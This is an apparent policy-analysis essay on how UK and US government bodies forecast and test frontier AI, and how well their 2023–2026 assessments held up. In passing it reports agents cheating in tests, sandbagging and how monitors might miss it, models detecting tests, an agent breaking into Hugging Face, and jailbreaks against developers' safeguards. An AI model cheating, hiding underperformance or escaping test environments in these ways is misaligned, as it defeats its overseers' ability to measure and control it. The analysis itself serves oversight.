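In the 2026 edition, GO-Science advised policymakers not to "over-fixate" on AGI, because the term has no agreed definition and AI could transform society before anyone builds AGI. That would be a good reason to drop the surveys and the Metaculus question about AGI, though GO-Science doesn't say it dropped them for that reason. That argument doesn't justify ignoring forecasts on narrower questions, such as when AI will reach a certain score on a mathematics test.

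Forecasters have published caveats of their own. Metaculus and FLI (the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk) began a project called AI Pathways with four scenarios set in 2030. Workshop teams of AI specialists and at least one professional forecaster then estimated probabilities for related questions. About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered the average question. The organisers advised readers to treat the results as having "low to moderate resilience". A civil servant could reasonably hesitate to give a minister a forecast based on so few answers.

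The remaining explanations are inferences, because no official has published a comparison of the two kinds of evidence. The most plausible is that a probability would look like the government's own opinion. If a GO-Science report repeats METR's measurement of a 12-hour time horizon, any error is mostly METR's, but if it repeats a 20% chance that AI progress will suddenly speed up, journalists will ask ministers whether they agree and what they are doing about it. The International AI Safety Report fits this explanation, since it has independent authors and does quote such probabilities, but it is only one case, and its authors may know the forecasting research better.

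Data are also easier than forecasts to fit into official documents. A scenario needs a starting point, such as what models can do today and what they cost, and Epoch AI has a separate page for many of these numbers. A forecast takes more explanation, because the reader has to know the exact question, the deadline, who answered and how accurate they have been before. If officials have deliberately left a scenario without a probability, a forecast also has no obvious place in it.

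GO-Science's use of Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives some support to this explanation. *AI in 2030* examines the computing power, investment, data, hardware and energy that AI developers would need to keep expanding at the current rate until 2030, then predicts what AI could do and how it would affect scientific research. GO-Science cites it for the growth of training datasets, the supply of human-written text and the growing stock of AI chips, but not for the predictions about what AI will be able to do. Those predictions appear in the document GO-Science cited and cover the same year as its own scenarios, so GO-Science probably left them out by choice.

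## Whether institutes should test models or follow broad trends

GO-Science might copy fewer figures from Epoch AI and METR if the British government collected more of its own. But the specialists who could collect them could also test models, and a public body can hire only so many. It has to decide how many to assign to trend monitoring, which means following many indicators over time, such as capability, computing power, investment and adoption.

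Testing models and following broad trends overlap. AISI's public trend lines come from two years of its own tests, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), so an institute that stopped testing would lose those trends too. The choice is harder for trends that no model test can show, such as how many firms use AI or how many people lose their jobs to it.

### The case for testing

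AISI makes the fullest case for testing. Its research agenda prioritises solutions that a government-backed organisation is best placed to deliver. Because AISI is part of the state, developers give it access that few outsiders get. As a "trusted testing partner", it can disable a model's filters, and it has had privileged access to tools for training companies' models further. Its position also lets it design tests with intelligence and law enforcement bodies that know how real attackers work, and its security-cleared staff can discuss things that a university laboratory would never hear about.

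Testing can also lead directly to repairs, because a working jailbreak shows a developer what to fix and a chart of rising cyber scores does not. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), writes that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. A separate exercise with the security company Grey Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. He doesn't say how many of these the developers fixed.

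### The case for following trends

Testing a model before release gives a few weeks' warning at best. Trend monitoring can give much more, because a large data centre takes a long time to build. An analyst who follows construction can see well in advance that a company will be able to train a much bigger model, though not what that model will be able to do.

Analysts also don't need a company's consent to follow broad trends. They can use public information to count job vacancies or estimate how many chips a Chinese developer owns. By contrast, AISI could easily lose its early access to closed models, as September's reports about the White House and British testers showed.

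Think tanks were asking for this kind of monitoring before AISI existed. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) said that the British government lacked the infrastructure and tools to track AI effectively, and that monitoring could reveal a need for new regulations to protect people or for more safety research. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* more specifically proposes that governments track AI spending and adoption in each sector, the use of AI for economically important tasks, and cases of harm across the country. It also suggests competitions to find flaws in widely used vision systems, so even this proposal includes some testing.

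Inside government, GO-Science also recommends "further modelling and tracking of trends" to find out whether technical limits could rule out its higher-adoption scenarios. It doesn't say who should do the work.

The main weakness of trend data is that officials can rarely use them to decide what to do. A minister who learns that the share of firms using AI rose from 20% to 25% doesn't know whether to be pleased or worried. It is easier to act on a finding that a new model can break into hospital networks, because the minister knows whom to contact.

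### The argument over a narrower remit

Since February 2025, most public criticism of AISI has been about which risks it covers rather than how it studies them. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told UK Parliament that the institute's work doesn't focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said it covers risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

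UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute feared AISI would now deal with a "far narrower set of concerns and risks". The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change disappointing for a similar reason, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised AISI's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, arguing that frontier AI has security flaws that make it dangerous in military use. The Center for Data Innovation, by contrast, said in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that AISI already paid too much attention to narrow risks and should have become an "AI Solutions Institute" that helps people use AI well.

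These complaints concern which subjects AISI covers, so they don't favour trend monitoring over testing. AISI could test every new model for bias, for example, and it could follow cyber-attacks for ten years without testing a model. A security remit does make it harder to justify hiring labour economists. Even so, AISI's research agenda of May 2025 added work on "societal resilience", with plans to track how businesses and individuals use AI and to model threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market.

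CAISI probably has less room to follow broad trends. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce told it to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks". Testers can demonstrate a cyber-attack in an afternoon, but demonstrating that AI is slowly reducing the number of junior jobs could take years. Carvao (2025) found Commerce Secretary Lutnick's announcement somewhat contradictory, because it promised both to uphold national security standards and not to limit innovators with them. FedScoop thought the centre's main role had stayed more or less the same. Both are probably right, because CAISI's predecessor also concentrated on testing.

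### AISI's Strategic Awareness team

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team for broader questions. Its job advertisement *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* says the team does "deep dives" on major uncertainties about where AI is heading, tracks indicators and warning signals, writes briefs for senior decision makers, and helps departments prepare. A new researcher might lead work on capability trends and forecasts, or on consequences such as job losses and loss of control. The methods include expert interviews, surveys, forecasting and analysis of AISI's test results.

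The advertisement also lists computing power, real-world adoption and AI outside the West among the useful specialisms. These are almost exactly the subjects that supporters of trend monitoring want governments to cover. Applicants should like "scrappy" work with fast feedback and care more about affecting policy than academic novelty. Pay ranges from £65,000 to £145,000, and applicants need security clearance.

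Earlier job advertisements put more emphasis on preparing government for AGI. One for a research lead, the AI Security Institute's *Strategic Awareness*, mentions tracking developments in real time and drawing on the institute's model evaluations. The institute's *Technical Engagement Lead- Strategic Awareness* describes a role briefing senior officials with presentations and interactive demonstrations. That is a sensible use of a testing institute, since officials may remember watching an AI agent break into a simulated network for longer than they remember a doubling time.

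The public sees very little of this. In April 2026 the team's page on AISI's website listed one post, the October 2025 summary of expert interviews about what AI still can't do. In it, AISI said it would keep tracking progress and hoped others would use its indicators, but it has not published regular updates to them.

One internal AISI document, "Automation of AI R&D", is publicly known because GO-Science cites it in its 2026 scenarios, for the idea that each generation of AI could help build the next one faster. The reference list describes it as an AISI deep dive, and the file number suggests a date of 24 July 2025. The Strategic Awareness team probably wrote it, since the team uses the term "deep dive" for its work. Outsiders can't tell whether the document says when this speed-up might happen or how likely it is. AISI may have good reasons to keep a brief for ministers private, but it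 could publish a short summary once other departments start citing the document in public.

### What AISI's posts are about

UK AISI's publications are another rough guide to its priorities. On 25 November 2026, its blog listed 33 posts from 2025 and 41 from 2026. The table sorts them by main subject, as judged from their titles and summaries.

| Main subject | 2025 | 2026 to 25 November |
|---|---|---|
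| Misbehaviour, control and oversight of AI systems | 8 | 10 |
| Cyber-attacks and cyber defence | 0 | 9 |
| Partnerships, grants and other institute news | 7 | 8 |
| Testing methods and tools | 5 | 6 |
| Crime and influence on people | 4 | 3 |
| Biology and chemistry | 0 | 2 |
| AI in the economy and broad trends | 3 | 2 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 33 | 41 |

Only five of the 74 posts, about 7%, are mainly about the economy or broad trends, and only one of those is mainly about work. It covers a pilot study by AISI and the government's Future of Work Unit of how much AI raises productivity on common tasks. Two of the cyber posts also measure trends, one in the length of tasks and the other in the lag of open-weight models. Counting them would raise the share to about 9%.

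Some posts could go in more than one row. AISI's incident report, its follow-up and the post on cheating all concern cyber tests but appear under misbehaviour. Moving them would raise the cyber count for 2026 from nine to 12.

The count is a much poorer guide to how AISI's staff spend their time. It shows no cyber posts in 2025, but AISI had built more than 80 automated cyber tests by May of that year. The jump in 2026 probably reflects public interest in Claude Mythos Preview more than a sudden change in staffing.

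Secrecy also distorts the count, especially for biology and for Strategic Awareness, whose main readers are officials. Beaumont mentions several exercises and briefings in 2025 to help national security bodies and other departments prepare for new capabilities, but none appears in the table. Every post also counts equally, whether it is a short notice about a partnership or the study of 177,000 AI tools. AISI could settle the question by publishing how many staff work in each team, which would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

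### An example with a team of 20

Suppose a smaller country has 20 specialists. A team of six needs four weeks to test a model properly, so it can test 12 in a 48-week working year. Developers release 24 models a year that are worth testing. Two analysts can follow one subject, or one source of data on that subject.

The team faces two problems. In the first, a developer hands over a model six weeks before release, and it turns out to be far better at hacking than any earlier one. In the second, employment among junior office workers falls by 1% a quarter compared with similar workers.

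| Split | Sudden jump in cyber capability | Slow rise in job losses |
|---|---|---|
| 18 testers, 2 analysts | Tests all 24 models, with a third of its time left to write harder tests; very likely to catch the jump before release | Analysts follow computing power, so the team learns of the losses from others |
| 12 testers, 8 analysts | Tests all 24 models but has no time for new tests; likely to catch the jump, perhaps after release if both groups are busy | Two analysts follow one source on jobs; the fall is clear after about a year |
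| 6 testers, 14 analysts | Tests 12 models and could miss the jump | Eight analysts follow four sources on jobs; the fall is clear after about six months |

The times in the last column depend on how noisy the data are. If each source has a standard error of two percentage points, a cautious analyst would wait for a fall of about four points, which takes four quarters. Averaging four independent sources halves the standard error to one point, because √4 = 2, so a fall of two points is enough. Real sources often share errors, which makes the gain smaller. The analyst would also have to work out whether AI or an ordinary recession had caused the fall.

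The six testers wouldn't do quite as badly as the table suggests, because they could choose the 12 models most likely to be dangerous. The analysts could help them by spotting which developers had bought the most computing power. But the trend data alone would probably not reveal the jump, just as AISI's trend lines did not predict how good Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would be. If the developer refused access, all three teams would miss the jump until the model came out.

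A split of 12 testers and eight analysts looks best if the team has to do everything itself. Moving six testers to analysis would bring news of job losses about six months sooner, which is useful, but retraining schemes and tax changes take years anyway. With six fewer testers, the team could fail to learn that a model is dangerous until it has harmed people.

### Whether outside groups can fill the gap

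However, outsiders can do much of the trend monitoring for the team, particularly on computing power and capability. Epoch AI already covers the first subject in the example, so the two analysts in the 18–2 team could follow jobs instead. That team would then notice the job losses after about a year, as quickly as the 12–8 team, and still test every model.

An institute that relied on other groups' data would need someone who can interpret it properly, as GO-Science's mistakes with growth rates show. Those groups might also change their methods or close, as RAND's forecasting programme did. A government could reduce that risk by paying for the data it most needs.

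Outsiders are less able to replace government staff who test models than those who follow broad trends. Groups such as METR and Irregular, like government institutes, need developers' consent for early access. They usually can't see the classified information that makes a government's tests more realistic. A company may also prefer to show an unreleased model to a state body that can keep secrets.

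Outside trend data are probably weakest on jobs for a country like Britain. GO-Science's sources on AI and work include a Stanford paper and Anthropic's figures on how people use Claude, neither of which can show how many British clerks have lost their jobs. The Office for National Statistics surveys British firms, and the tax authority receives payroll data from employers. A government can use those payroll records without asking an AI company for anything, so privileged access, usually an argument for testing models, here favours analysing trends.

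## How the assessments held up and what governments did with them

A government that divides its specialists between testing and trend monitoring also needs to know how often their findings are right and whether anyone acts on them. The first official assessments of frontier AI date from October 2023, so some can now be checked.

### Seven statements and what happened next

The oldest statements in the table come from the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which GO-Science wrote for the Bletchley summit.

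| Statement | Date | What was known then | What happened | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science: frontier models will almost certainly become more capable | October 2023 | Models had improved as developers used more computing power and data | They did | Right, but too safe to be useful |
| GO-Science: agents need better planning, memory and self-correction to do more than basic tasks alone | October 2023 | AutoGPT, an early agent, often got stuck in a loop | By February 2026 the best models succeeded at half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours | Right about the obstacles, too vague about timing |
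| AISI: the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles about every eight months | December 2025 | Tests of models released up to October 2025 | AISI's next estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models exceeded that trend | Too cautious, though AISI had called the figure an upper bound |
| AISI: models still struggle with realistic cyber-attacks in several stages | December 2025 | Low success rates on the second and third flags of one range | Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in April 2026 | Right, but for only about four months |
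| AISI: no evidence yet that models spontaneously try to underperform or copy themselves | December 2025 | A search of over 2,700 test transcripts | In 2026 agents cheated in tests and attacked outsiders, which is different misbehaviour | Accurate about AISI's own evidence, but easy to read as reassurance |
| International AI Safety Report: AI could complete tasks lasting several days by 2030 | February 2026 | An 80% time horizon of 30 minutes, doubling every seven months | AISI put the recent doubling time at 4.2 months | Probably too cautious, but nobody can be sure before 2030 |
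| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind American models | May 2026 | Results on nine benchmarks | Other estimates for Chinese or open models were mostly 4–7 months | Defensible, perhaps too strong |

The estimates of speed were too cautious, and so was AISI's prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy range. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the pace of progress had surprised the institute. The three errors are closer to a single mistake because they largely reflect the same acceleration.

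Anyone who planned around the eight-month doubling time would have been badly wrong. In mid-2025, AISI estimated that the best models could complete tasks that take an expert a little over an hour. An expert would need 20 hours for the cyber range The Last Ones. Reaching that level would take about 4.3 more doublings, or 35 months, which means spring 2028. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts in May 2026. This comparison overstates the forecast's error a little, because AISI allows models far more computing on its ranges than on the short tasks behind the trend. Even so, two years is a large error for a department deciding when to replace old computers.

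GO-Science's 2023 paper made few errors, partly because it gave few dates. It suggested that future models might learn to tell when they were being tested, and models have since done so. It also reported that the experts consulted for it expected AGI between 2025 and 2070, or never. That range was too wide to be proved wrong or to help officials decide when to start preparing.

The statement about spontaneous misbehaviour is the hardest to judge. AISI used an automated monitor to look for models that reasoned in writing about sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. It found none, although in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. AISI warned that the monitor might miss some kinds of sandbagging. That warning looks more important now that AISI has found models cheating without mentioning it in their reasoning, since they could presumably sandbag without mentioning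 it too.

Others think there was already evidence against the statement. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that growing evidence shows models already sandbag, and cites work by Apollo Research. The disagreement may partly be about the word "spontaneously", since researchers often give a model a reason to underperform and then see whether it does. AISI now also tests whether models sabotage research without prompting. In a second version of the test, a model takes over a task that another model has started to sabotage, and AISI checks whether the second model reports the problem or carries on. AISI regards the unprompted tests as better evidence of what a model would do on its own.

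CAISI's eight-month figure can't be checked in the same way, because there is no agreed measure of the true lag. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts China 6–7 months behind. It also estimates that the lag would be 13–14 months if Chinese companies couldn't benefit from following American ones, for instance by training on their models' output. AISI's December 2025 report put open models four to eight months behind, taking the lower figure from Artificial Analysis's index and the higher one from METR's tasks. AISI later gave a longer lag for cyber-attacks alone for most of 2025, so readers who applied the earlier range to hacking would have expected open models to catch up too soon.

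### Whether anyone foresaw the incidents of 2026

No unit seems to have published a warning that agents in a test would break into outside organisations, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. But several had noticed parts of the problem. CAISI had found agents cheating in its own tests by December 2025, and in April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated environments had worked out who was running it. On 18 March, four months before the break-in, a parliamentarian raised the gap in reporting by asking how AISI would receive systematic information about incidents involving autonomous systems in critical infrastructure.

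The closest published warning came from GO-Science on 15 June. It listed AI systems operating outside human control among the risks that could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability. The first big incident followed within a month. But GO-Science gave no probability or date, and its warning gave officials no particular reason to check a testing laboratory's internet connection. The House of Lords Library had explained in its briefing on loss of control that policymakers can't easily prepare when the likelihood, nature and timing of an incident are all uncertain.

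AISI was in a better position than anyone to connect these signs, but its own tests still went wrong in July. Its April experiment should probably have made it more careful about what agents could access.

AISI has since given a much broader warning. On 29 November, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote about AI systems that could improve themselves without human involvement in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They said this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also believe AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they "remain highly uncertain".

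The second claim has no date or probability, so it will be almost impossible to score. Outsiders can partly check the first. METR investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic and published its findings in early November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

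Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that the company has already crossed it. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation. This is good support for AISI's claim that self-improvement has come closer, but it covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

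### Assessments that led to action

The letter to Burnham had the most visible effect of any assessment. He quoted it to a committee of MPs on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. AISI will also publish proposals for international standards.

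A cyber-attack the week before also contributed. It was apparently carried out with help from AI, and it forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who attributes Burnham's new interest to both the attack and the letter. The review of every department's cyber defences was clearly a response to the attack. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence, so the letter can't have prompted that spending, although earlier advice from AISI might have.

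AISI's Zero Energy result led to public security advice almost at once. According to Help Net Security, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, added that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It is unknown how many organisations followed the advice.

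The evidence about developers' safeguards is also fairly specific. The UK government (2025) had said only that AISI was helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities, but the law firm Burges Salmon describes one case in more detail. AISI repeatedly attacked the biological safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, with access to versions that don't refuse requests and to the written reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. It found over a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed the product, how it enforces its policies and how it trains its filters. AISI's account of its July incident also prompted Anthropic to do its own investigation of Mythos 5. The Indian Express reports Anthropic's claim that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but this doesn't show that the company changed the model.

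In US procurement, CAISI has an agreement but no proven result yet. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced on 18 March that CAISI would support USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out and adopt AI tools. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, runs the platform. According to MeriTalk, CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing. GSA says the aim is to test systems more consistently before agencies use them. For example, an agency might compare how often two models leave out an important fact when they summarise benefit claims. That comparison would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether a model can attack a power station. Neither agency's announcement introduces a procurement rule or names a purchase that changed.

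GO-Science says that departments across government have used its scenarios to stress-test policies and that the scenarios are "in regular demand". Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes another use that GO-Science recommends, in which officials choose a future they want and work back from 2030 to the steps needed to reach it. The health department adapted the scenarios, so at least one department has used them. But neither GO-Science nor the article identifies a policy that changed as a result. A stress test can be useful without changing a policy, because it may show officials that their plan already works, but outsiders can't tell such a test from one that everyone ignored.

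Least is known about AISI's exercises with security agencies. Beaumont wrote in December 2025 that they helped teams plan for new capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis, so that Britain would not be "caught off guard when the frontier shifts". In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government had improved AI model security and built resilience, and that AISI works with the national security community. Neither described a specific exercise or a plan that changed because of one.

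### What auditors and parliaments have checked

These claims need an outside check, but there seems to be no published audit of whether AISI's assessments made a difference. *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026) and the guide for organisations using AI that the National Audit Office (NAO) published in May both concentrate on how public services use AI.

The Public Accounts Committee, which follows up such audits in Parliament, has also looked at the government's use of AI. In *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, Mian (2026) told the committee that AISI's parent department would be late in carrying out five of the committee's recommendations. A framework for buying AI, for instance, had slipped to September 2026. MPs could track AISI's promises in the same way, starting with its plan to publish regular trend reports.

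Other committees have mostly asked questions rather than published findings. In the September letter that UK Parliament published, the chair of the Commons science committee asked whether incident reporting requirements were adequate and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. The Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026) is a letter about frontier models dated 25 June. The NCSC replied on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. The Treasury Committee published both letters on 2 September, nearly seven weeks after the reply.

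Favourable outside reviews may repeat official claims. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call AISI "highly effective". They rely on its parent department's annual report for the claim that it found dozens of vulnerabilities, and on a post by AISI for the claim that non-profits use its tools. Both claims may well be true, but their article doesn't independently confirm them.

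### Why a good warning can look wrong

If people act on a warning and prevent the harm, the warning may look like a false alarm. The Brier score, in which lower is better, shows how this can happen. Suppose AISI correctly puts the chance of a major AI-assisted attack on hospitals next year at 30%, while a complacent rival forecaster says 5%. If nobody acts, AISI does better on average, with an expected score of 0.21 compared with about 0.27 for the rival.

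Now suppose hospitals take AISI's advice and halve the true chance to 15%. AISI's expected score is then 0.15 and the rival's is about 0.14, so the rival looks like the better forecaster only because hospitals acted on AISI's warning.

AISI could instead give two forecasts, 30% if hospitals do nothing and 15% if they improve their defences. That would be more honest, but only the forecast whose condition came true could be scored. Researchers could also compare hospitals that acted with those that didn't, though the ones that acted may already have been better run. It is much easier to score predictions that a warning can hardly affect, such as whether a model will solve Zero Energy by the end of the year.

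The NCSC has said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. If no such attack happens by late 2028, the public won't know whether the preparations worked or the danger was never that great. A rise in reported attacks would also be ambiguous, because people who have been warned look harder for signs of AI.

### What secrecy hides

AISI and CAISI publish only part of what they find. Either unit may have privately warned ministers or developers about the incidents of 2026 or told them there was nothing to worry about, so outsiders can't judge from the public record how good the units' advice has been.

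Secrecy also makes it hard to tell what the units could examine. After the reports that Washington had asked developers to withhold new models from British testers, ministers never confirmed whether AISI had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express. If it had, its advice that autumn may have had gaps that outsiders can't see.

The units could be scored without revealing their secrets. AISI could give dated predictions to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members already see classified material, and the committee could publish how many came true. AISI would have to include some predictions it expected to be difficult, since otherwise it could get a perfect score by predicting only that models will keep improving.
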